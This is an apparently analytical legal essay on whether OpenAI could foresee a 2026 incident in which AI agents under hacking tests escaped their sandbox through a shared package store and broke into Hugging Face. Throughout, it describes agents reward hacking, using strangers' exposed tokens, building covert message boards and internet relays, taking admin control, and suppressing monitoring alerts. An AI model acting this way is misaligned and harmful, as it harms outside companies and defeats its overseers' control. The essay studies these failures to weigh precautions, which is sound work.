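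The trend was less public than it now looks. Peters had shared an estimate in June 2025, and OpenAI published its own jump from 27% to 76% that December. But AISI estimated its figure of 4.7 months internally in February 2026 and published it only after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both outpaced it. A small laboratory relying on public figures in March 2026 could easily have underestimated the rate of progress.

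For OpenAI, the third premise matters most, and the company's own documents supply it. A company that writes "we expect models to reach this level soon" and then plans on that basis has actual knowledge of the risk, so a claimant doesn't need to show what it should have read. OpenAI could answer that it was mainly thinking about customers misusing a released model, and its December statement does concentrate on misuse. But a model has the same skill regardless of who runs it. Two OpenAI employees also co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, which calls the "rapid emergence" of these abilities a central finding.

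### Why the forecasts fell short

Earlier evaluations estimated the growth rate of hacking ability more accurately than its level. Projected forward from June 2025, Peters's estimate of a six-minute horizon that doubles every five months gives about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus's estimate for that month's models was three hours, ten times as long.

Most of that difference probably comes from how the researchers ran the tests. Peters gave models one attempt at each task, while Lyptus let them use up to two million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens and says this understates what models can do. In its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

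ExploitGym scores for the same model also differ. GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks (13%) in the paper, but Neowin reports a June score of 26% for the same model and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 produced nearly all its solutions in the first half hour, whereas Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. A short time limit therefore hides more of a strong model's ability than of a weak one's.

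RAND saw the effect of better tools in a study of novices, who struggled with the harder capture-the-flag challenges even when they had eight hours and an August 2025 model to chat with. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people with no security expertise can now solve all of those challenges using an agent.

Other tests were not hard enough to measure a model's full ability. AISI's longest hacking task takes a person 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so nobody could tell from them how much further its ability went. METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks because the model cheated so often. In its report of 26 June, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if attempts with cheating are excluded, and over 270 hours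 if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

These problems make precise forecasting hard, but they are a poor excuse for weak precautions. The testers said at the time that their scores were too low, and a developer that knows its measurements run low should allow for that. A test that every new model passes is also no grounds for reassurance. OpenAI accepted this in February when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out.

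Another objection is that nobody can foresee skills that nobody trained for. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a paper from February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, gives this some support. It describes the hacking agents of the day as limited by "fixed pipelines and brittle reasoning". But it also predicts that hacking agents will develop as software-engineering agents did, from fixed workflows into systems that learn through training. And OpenAI cannot really make this objection, because it said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

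OpenAI's best evidence is that some tests may have made models look more dangerous than they were. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol still had limitations against hardened targets. OpenAI's hardest test gave Sol several days, the source code of widely used and hardened software, and a setup that could follow many lines of attack in parallel. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical because, by the company's account, it found credible weaknesses and got partway to exploiting some of them but never produced a complete working attack.

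Days before the attack, OpenAI had a reason to doubt that Sol could break into the best-defended software. But a model that falls short of Critical can still be High, and a package store inside a test environment may be an easier target than a web browser that security teams have attacked for years.

The number of agents matters too. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of breaking into a system, and their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, which would lower that figure, but OpenAI's agents also passed discoveries to each other, which would raise it. A success rate that looks negligible in test results can make at least one break-in very likely when a company launches tens of thousands of agents.

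### Sudden abilities and gradual ones

Researchers had argued about surprising jumps in ability for years before Mythos Preview. In 2022 Jason Wei and other researchers, mostly at Google, described "emergent" abilities, which larger models have but smaller models lack, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. The next year three researchers at Stanford, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model gets credit only for a perfectly correct answer, its score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even though the model is improving steadily.

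If an attack takes 32 steps and one mistake ends the attempt, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 3% of its attempts. At 95% it finishes 19%, and at 98% it finishes 52%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore make a model that seemed harmless seem dangerous to someone who counts finished attacks. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the actual numbers are less extreme.

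AISI's results on "The Last Ones" fit the pattern. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22 with Mythos Preview, a big improvement in an ability that earlier models already had in part. The ability looks new if only finished attacks are counted, because no earlier model finished and Mythos Preview finished 3 times out of 10. Only finished attacks matter to a victim, so for Hugging Face the jump would be real. But a developer can also track the steps, and a model that regularly gets halfway through a network attack is a warning that the next one might finish.

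Later work on agents followed this idea and looked for quantities that change smoothly, such as time horizons. Time horizons are a better basis for extrapolation than pass rates, but AISI cautions that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were soon both well above the curve.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the main difficulty for the view that the rise was predictable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

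The lead Epoch AI found is in exploitation, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. The evidence is less clear for discovery, which means finding the weakness. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 major organizations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free model use into the search, so extra effort could explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked internet software that AI scanners had already examined, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery. An attacker needs both skills, but the surprise was only in exploitation.

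Some observers doubt that there was a break in the trend. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that models were already sophisticated hackers throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 had been a notable jump in February 2026. The AI commentator Zvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview fits the trend once you account for the time elapsed and its greater size, although he thinks the renewed ability to build bigger models was effectively a break. If he is right, outsiders had more reason to be surprised than the developer, which knows how big its model is before testing it.

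Even if the seven months are real, they may not amount to much of an excuse. If ability doubles every D months, a model that is m months ahead of the trend is 2^(m/D) times above expectation. For m = 7 and AISI's D = 4.7, that is 2^1.49, or about 2.8. The answer changes with the doubling time and across Epoch's interval:

| Doubling time | 3 months ahead | 7 months ahead | 13 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
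| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | 6.8 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, in The Decoder) | 1.4 times | 2.3 times | 4.9 times |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |

The table combines Epoch's lead, which comes from an index of test scores, with doubling times, which come from time horizons. This requires assuming that a model would be equally far ahead on both measures. The results are rough, but they give a sense of scale.

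If Lyptus's three-hour horizon for the models of February 2026 doubled every 5.7 months, it would reach about 5.5 hours by July, and a model seven months ahead of that would have a horizon of about 13 hours. This difference seems unlikely to change whether a careful laboratory would let thousands of unfiltered agents share a route to the internet. Either agent can do at least most of a working day's worth of expert hacking, and can make repeated attempts without getting tired.

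An error of this size matters more for a laboratory that schedules its precautions by the trend. Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026 with a level of hacking ability that Epoch's trend line does not reach until around November. A laboratory that planned to strengthen its sandboxes in the autumn, just before it expected such a model, would have been unprepared in the spring through no obvious fault of its own.

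By July, OpenAI could no longer rely on whatever excuse the jump had provided in April. It had been planning for High models since December and treating its own as High since February. Mythos Preview had been public knowledge for three months, and Epoch had published its estimate of the seven-month lead on 11 June, almost four weeks before the agents got out.

A developer that builds the first model above the trend, as Anthropic did, has the strongest claim to surprise because it has no outside results to learn from. But it can test the model during training. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview did markedly better than an earlier version, finishing a second simulated network that no model had finished before. Test results could therefore change greatly from one month to the next, so a sandbox's adequacy for one version is weak evidence that it will be adequate for the next.

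## Warnings that models would break out of their tests

A model that hacks well might still spend a whole test doing what the tester asked. OpenAI could estimate from GPT-5.6 Sol's scores what the model might achieve outside its sandbox, but the scores were much weaker evidence of whether it would try to get out. To judge that, a developer has to look at how its models behave when a task goes badly.

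The chance of a break-out depends on both how often agents try and how often they succeed. If one in 100 of the 20,000 agents in the earlier example tries to leave the sandbox, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance that at least one agent gets out is about 18%. If training then makes the agents ten times as likely to try but no more skilled, the chance rises to about 86%.

### Reward hacking

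Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and training makes the behavior that earned a high score more likely. If the grader checks only the result, an agent that finds a cheat gets the same reward as one that does the work, so it learns to cheat. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well by means the tester did not intend.

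OpenAI has known about reward hacking for a decade. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. In its technical report, OpenAI says reward hacking is present in all current frontier language models.

Most cheats are minor, such as finding the answer on a public website, but a model that can hack has more ways to cheat. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved in the July attack and found that one agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, had exploited a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and got its reward. Another agent had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, but the interface had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on its machine and changed the time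 that way. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

A model is more likely to cheat on an impossible task because it has no honest way to score. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI could fairly reply that the 198 tasks no model had solved were not necessarily impossible, and that a test of maximum ability needs very hard tasks.

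It could also say that a company can expect frequent minor cheating without expecting a break-in. But at least one person at OpenAI had considered that possibility. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, who says that one of their topics there was what happens when models become "good enough to reward-hack their way through the infrastructure they use". Herbert-Voss made the remark after the attack and now runs an automated hacking company, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

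### What the field had seen before July 2026

The closest public precedent appears in OpenAI's own 2024 system card for o1, one of its first models trained to reason at length. During a capture-the-flag challenge, the target machine failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. Without being asked to, the model explored the test network, found a management service that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the challenge that revealed the flag.

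OpenAI judged the behavior benign, and nothing escaped its test infrastructure. But it also noted that when the model's goal proved impossible, the model gathered more access and used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way. The "confluence" OpenAI described two years later included much of the same behavior, along with messages between agents.

Other public evidence came from tests in which researchers asked models to escape. In March 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* tested models in 18 deliberately vulnerable setups. Results like these show how well models can escape when asked, but provide little evidence of what a model would do unasked.

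In the Mythos episode of April 2026, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so and then, KQED reports, built a route to the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the breakout but not the internet route, so only the route is evidence of what the model tends to do unasked.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, has the broadest evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information. The report documents 44 incidents, including sandbox escapes, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

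According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the incidents came from published system cards, METR's own tests and private reports by the companies. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. Its examples of overreach include breaking out of sandboxes and using exploits to reach the internet. Competitors could not see each other's private reports in full, but anyone could read the conclusion, and OpenAI, as a participant, would struggle to argue that it had missed it.

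The report was also reassuring in some respects. METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions outside artificial scenarios to gain long-term power. It also found that agents could not hide a large unauthorized operation from a company that was actively investigating, though this is reassuring only if the company investigates.

Some security practitioners say none of this was new. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, says its automated attack agent got beyond a co-founder's home network in 2019 through a misconfigured firewall. Evan Peña of Armadin, another security startup, describes an agent that tried to leave the machine hosting a capture-the-flag exercise because the flag might be on the system behind it. Both sell security products. Their accounts would help a court decide what a competent engineer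 should have known, but they date from August 2026, so a laboratory could not have read them in June.

The public record before 8 July contained cheating, sandbox escapes and at least one unrequested push onto the internet. None of these episodes involved agents breaking into another company's live systems, so OpenAI's claim to have been surprised is strongest on that point, at least if the public record was all it had.

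### Inside OpenAI, April to July

It had much more. The dates below come from OpenAI, which reconstructed many of the events after the attack. The last column lists only people who, according to OpenAI, noticed something at the time.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to the package store, the first known case | None reported |
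| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet through the store and fails | None reported |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving each other notes in the store | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store | An internal team, at around this time |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run take administrator control of the store | None reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning of the research network | On-call responders, who let the run continue |
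| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the store | Incident responders, who find the takeover |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI blocks the known routes and rebuilds the store | The security team |
| 7 July | Hacking tests restart | Whoever approved the restart |

The trouble in May began with office and science tasks, not hacking tests. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that its sandbox blocked. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After a long effort, the agent tried to get the documents through the package store. On 12 May an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in the store for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

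The next day a third agent needed the same file. This one had controlled internet access, guessed that the file might have come from Hugging Face, and searched there with a login token that a user had exposed. On 26 May, agents with the same kind of access found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay for web traffic there.

About six weeks before the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents were using strangers' credentials on the platform they would later break into. This happened in unrelated research, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting it to the intrusion. The lack of a direct connection matters little, however, because foreseeability depends on the kind of event.

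It is much less clear what OpenAI's staff knew of this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw some instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say that the team saw the activity on Hugging Face. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but the researchers may have learned this only after the attack.

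By 27 June the evidence had reached responders, who traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. Agents had taken administrator control of the store the evening before, and they kept it until the accidental outage of 4 July ended the episode. A similar accident may have ended the main part of the attack on Hugging Face a week later.

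OpenAI responded more seriously on 5 July. It took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the login that many test runs had shared, and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. It reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. OpenAI's public summary dates the rebuild to 8 July, but its technical report and Wijk and colleagues both date it to 6 July.

About twelve hours after the rebuilt store came online, it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. This suggested that the repair was working, but that something in the research environment was still trying to get out.

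OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July. The first agents in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied started at around 21:00 UTC, and agents reached the internet about three hours later, at 00:06.

The rebuild had also erased the agents' messages, but not what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed, and later found that training had, in rare cases, rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. The agents had a new message board within a day of the restart.

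### Whether one team's knowledge is the company's

Suppose the team that saw the message board in May never told anyone in security. Did OpenAI know about it?

A company can know things only through its people, so courts use rules to decide whose knowledge counts. Section 2332 of the California Civil Code treats a company as having notice of anything its representatives have notice of and should, using ordinary care, pass on to it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others, similarly attributes an employee's knowledge of a fact to the company if the fact is material to the employee's duties.

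Under either rule, what the on-call responders knew on 27 June almost certainly counts as OpenAI's knowledge, because handling such alerts was their job. It is less clear whether the May observation counts. If the team was responsible for watching how agents behaved in training, the same reasoning applies. If its members came across the activity while working on something else, a court would have to decide whether they should have reported it. It seems that any employee of an AI laboratory should report an agent's forbidden internet access.

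It is less clear whether a court may combine pieces of knowledge held by different employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 criminal case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining the innocent states of mind of several employees.

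An ordinary negligence claimant can mostly avoid that dispute by relying on constructive knowledge. A reasonable company that runs thousands of hacking agents would have a way to get reports from its research team to its responders. If OpenAI had no such system, the claimant can argue that its ignorance was part of the negligence. OpenAI comes close to accepting this by listing weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs among the causes of the incident.

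Seniority matters more for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. In California, a company generally owes them for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or had authorized or approved the conduct. That rule could give legal weight to OpenAI's statement that the message board and its significance were not apparent to the "leaders" responsible for incident response on 5 July. The statement leaves open the possibility that more junior staff had known about the board for eight days.

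### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package store. This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI left a known flaw unrepaired, but a weaker answer to the charge that it relied on the store at all. Agents had already reached the internet through the store on 26 May and taken control of the store on 26 June, the second time through a flaw that was also new, so another undiscovered flaw in the same product was a realistic possibility.

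The claim that the significance of the warnings was not apparent is somewhat understandable. To the responders on 5 July, the episode may have looked like a damaged internal service, and they handled it much as a security team would handle a compromised server. No outsider had complained. To see it as a warning about Hugging Face, they would have needed to know about the May activity or infer that agents that would take over OpenAI's own systems would treat other companies' systems the same way. That inference is not difficult, but it is easier to make in hindsight.

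OpenAI also appeals to hindsight. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered a faster response, and in the summary it published the same day that they "should have." A claimant will quote the summary. But both statements carry the same qualification about hindsight, so neither is an admission that staff acted unreasonably at the time.

The table above lists only the events that turned out to matter, and its readers already know the outcome. A fair judgment would also require knowing how many other alerts the same staff handled in those weeks and how many came to nothing. But the warning of 27 June does not depend on hindsight, because the responders identified the test, the message board and the movement through the network within the company's own systems while the run was still going.

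OpenAI had also invested in software that reads agents' written reasoning and flags misbehavior. It ran this software on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the hacking tests. It is therefore hard to argue that the company had never thought to watch for such misbehavior.

### What other developers and testers found

The day before the 21 July announcement, OpenAI disclosed a different escape. An unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and OpenAI had paused it. KQED gives no date for the escape, but if it happened before 8 July, it was another warning.

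Over the next few months, most of the large developers disclosed incidents of their own. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Anthropic announced on 30 July that a review of 141,006 earlier test runs had found three cases in which its Claude models reached real organizations' live systems. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

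Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Most agents in a well-built test have no route to a real company, so this low rate is little evidence of what they would do if they had one.

Human error made several of the incidents possible. Irregular, which tests models for several developers, had misconfigured a test and accidentally given agents internet access. In OpenAI's case, disclosed by the company on 4 August, its models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) dates the incident to July. A similar problem at Meta was public by 11 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in an outside service, and Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as in Anthropic's case, according to LobsterBlog.

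These agents did not have to break out of a sandbox, so their conduct is poor evidence of how strong sandboxes need to be. It is better evidence of what agents may do after breaking out, because agents given a hacking task and an open connection attacked real targets. Some of them may have believed the targets were part of the exercise. That would make the attacks less sinister, but they would still be just as foreseeable.

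AISI, the British testing institute, deliberately gave models internet access in its July tests. The models took 19 actions aimed at compromising real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities and tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. AISI disclosed this on 4 August and said that the 19 actions came from "a few connected behaviors" and that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

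The institute did not yet know whether the agent had understood that its actions were real. In October it reported that, in a replay of the scenario with Mythos 5, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. A developer that reads this result has little excuse for relying on a line in the instructions to protect outsiders.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had also seen agents break out of their tests by 11 August, according to Axios. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during tests.

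In a further incident at OpenAI on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out, agents that had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure were able to read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. California cites that disclosure in its complaint, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

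### What a later developer can foresee

OpenAI argues that every major laboratory has the same problem. This helps its case on fairness and may help on industry custom, but it weakens its case on foreseeability, because a reasonable laboratory would plan for a problem that common.

However, nearly all the disclosures by other developers came after 21 July, so they cannot show what OpenAI should have known on 7 July. Anthropic noticed its own incidents only when it searched for them, which suggests that OpenAI was not the only company failing to look. The stronger evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July is its own experience in May and June, together with METR's report.

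Later tests are different, because from 21 July every developer knew that agents under test could break into another company. From 26 August, developers could also read how shared services, impossible tasks and messages between agents had contributed to the break-in. By 1 September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. A developer that repeats OpenAI's setup without changing the conditions that contributed to the break-in could hardly call another one unforeseeable, even if the agents find a new flaw.

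The disclosures also weaken some of the excuses developers are likely to make. Developers can no longer assume that an outside testing company has blocked internet access, since that assumption was wrong for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. After OpenAI's October disclosure, developers also cannot assume that an alarm will keep working if the agents can reach the alarm system.

The warning also applies outside hacking tests. The agents that first tried to get past OpenAI's package store were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file. A developer that isolates its hacking tests but gives agents in routine training a shared route to the internet would be ignoring the earliest warnings in OpenAI's record.

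## Weighing precautions against risk in a capability test

California alleges that OpenAI tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), published by the Deccan Chronicle. Reasonable care does not require every safeguard a laboratory could add, though nearly all of them look necessary after an accident. Leaving out a precaution is careless if the expected harm it would have prevented outweighs the burden of adding it, including any interference with the test.

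### A sunken barge

On 4 January 1944, a tug was moving barges around a busy part of New York harbor. Two men adjusted the lines that held a row of six barges to a pier, and soon afterwards the row broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. The tugs that came to help had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before the row broke loose.

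Was the barge's owner partly to blame for the bargee's absence? In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depends on the probability that a barge will break loose (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

These quantities change with place and time. A barge is more dangerous when a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded. Similarly, a sandbox that is good enough for a weak model may not be good enough for a strong one. Hand also considered the burden of precautions, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the bargee should have been aboard during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. The owner therefore bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

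Hand's formula compares the precaution's cost with the entire expected loss, as if the precaution would remove all the risk. Few precautions do. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent more incidents like the July attack. The modern, marginal form of the test therefore counts only the improvement:

B < (p0 − p1) × L

Here p0 is the probability of harm without the precaution and p1 is the probability with it. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the one law-and-economics scholars now use.

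The probability in the marginal form is the probability of harm, not of a break-out. The bargee could not have stopped the row from breaking loose, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored him. But he would have gone below, found the leak and called for help. Similarly, someone watching a hacking test may not prevent a break-out, but they can end it before the agents reach a stranger's servers.

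*Carroll Towing* is a federal maritime decision, and California juries do not have to apply its formula. They decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the distinction in *Cabral* between stopping a truck for a snack and stopping for an emergency rests on the same comparison of risk and burden.

### What a two-week pause has to achieve

Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alert during a hacking test, and the developer must decide whether to pause the test for two weeks. The pause would cost $3 million in idle staff, abandoned runs and delay. If the agents broke into an outside company, the loss would be $20 million. These figures are invented.

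The pause breaks even if it lowers the probability of an intrusion by B ÷ L, which is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percentage points. If the pause would cut the probability from 25% to 5%, it prevents an expected loss of $4 million, and the developer should pause. A cut to only 15% would prevent $2 million, so the developer could reasonably look for a cheaper precaution.

Waiting lowers the risk only if staff use the time to find and fix problems. OpenAI briefly stopped its hacking tests in early July, and its agents reached the internet within hours of the restart.

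The break-even point changes a great deal with the size of the loss:

| Loss from an intrusion (invented) | Fall in probability that justifies a $3 million pause |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 60 percentage points |
| $20 million | 15 percentage points |
| $100 million | 3 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 0.3 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 0.03 percentage points |

A developer doesn't know in advance which row applies. Suppose an intrusion has a 94% chance of costing $5 million, a 5% chance of costing $100 million and a 1% chance of costing $5 billion, perhaps because agents tamper with software that thousands of companies then install. The average loss is 0.94 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.01 × 5,000, or $59.7 million, and the break-even point is about 5 percentage points. The worst case contributes $50 million of that average. Without it, the average would be $9.7 million and the break-even point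 about 31 points. So the decision depends mostly on an outcome that nobody has observed and that has only a 1% chance of following an intrusion.

This makes the formula easy to abuse, because anyone can justify any precaution by imagining a big enough disaster. A claimant should have to show that the disaster was a real possibility. Some evidence suggests that it was in this case. Hugging Face supplies models and datasets to many other developers, and OpenAI reports that on 13 July its agents modified one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories and opened a draft request to merge the change. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached the live platform.

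Few public figures exist for the actual loss or the burden of precautions. Hugging Face's CEO, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Delangue wanted the resources for building cyber defenses, so the request is not an estimate of the damage.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause, after the attack, in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work but gave no dollar figure. Pausing one hacking test for two weeks should be a far smaller burden than pausing that training.

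### What the precautions would have cost the test

The filters OpenAI turned off would have blocked the test, but its public products have other safeguards that do different jobs. In Codex, its coding product, the agent has standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this setup can make attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure over 100 times rarer than under the simpler instructions it uses for research models. It also found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked.

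In the earlier example of 20,000 agents, the chance of a break-out was about 18%. If the agents tried to leave a hundredth as often, it would drop to about 0.2%. If a break-out caused a $20 million loss, this would reduce the expected loss by about $3.6 million, much more than it would cost to write some instructions and use existing software.

However, a test of maximum ability may not be able to use production settings. One purpose of such a test is to find out what the model could do for someone who removes its instructions, such as a thief with a stolen copy. An agent told to be careful may also try fewer ways of attacking its assigned target, so a low score could reflect caution instead of a lack of skill.

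OpenAI reports how much these settings reduce attacks but not how much they reduce scores. A developer could measure the effect on scores by running a sample of tasks with and without them. If the scores barely changed, the developer would have little reason to use the simpler instructions. A narrower instruction to attack only the assigned target should distort scores less, but it would be weak protection by itself, because many of OpenAI's agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway.

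The network path was easier to give up, because the target programs ran inside the test environment and hacking them did not require the internet. Agents would still have needed ordinary software, since they do worse on the tasks without it and the test would then understate their ability. OpenAI could have supplied that software by putting a fixed collection of packages in each sandbox, or by giving each agent its own package store with no outside connection. Someone would have had to prepare the collection, and some runs would have failed because a package was missing.

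OpenAI removed the package store from this research environment after the attack. It says it restored a more limited and secure way to run code "fairly quickly", although many kinds of work stayed paused for longer. It now bars high-risk work from connecting to the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content when a task needs them.

Keeping the agents apart would have improved the test. They were supposed to work alone, and a score means little if hundreds of agents share answers. Accurate measurement alone was a reason to block the message board, so it is hard for OpenAI to argue that isolation was too great a sacrifice.

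Monitoring takes computing power and staff time. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. If a test used $5 million of computing (another invented figure), monitoring would cost $1 million and would break even if it lowered the probability of a $20 million loss by 5 percentage points. It would not affect the score as long as it only read what the agents did.

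In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more and more computing power. OpenAI could fairly say that a reasonable developer did not need a system this elaborate in June. Choi writes that the law would not expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice.

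But a simpler monitor might have been enough, because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the grader. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. During its investigation, though, OpenAI tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behavior it already knew had occurred. If the current system benefits from that tuning, the estimate overstates what a monitor could have caught in July.

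An alarm is only useful if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the responders let the run continue. Stopping a test wastes unfinished runs and delays the results, and most alarms may be false, but the first stop can be short. If stopping for a few hours costs $50,000 (again an invented figure), it pays for itself if it has at least a one in 400 chance of preventing a $20 million loss. Staff can use those hours to look for the much stronger evidence needed to justify a two-week pause.

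OpenAI now follows a rule of this kind. For the most severe alerts, it expects on-call staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI could also have launched the agents in stages. Wijk and colleagues found that many more agents joined the board when OpenAI started further sets on 10 and 11 July, two to three days after the first messages. Reading a sample of records before each launch would have taken some time but would not have affected the scores.

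### The tasks that no model had solved

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. Removing the 198 unsolved tasks might seem the least burdensome precaution.

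Removing the unsolved tasks would have damaged the test more than most other precautions. If a new model is better than every earlier one, the difference should show up first on those tasks. OpenAI also could not remove only the impossible ones, because it isn't always easy to tell whether a weakness can be exploited.

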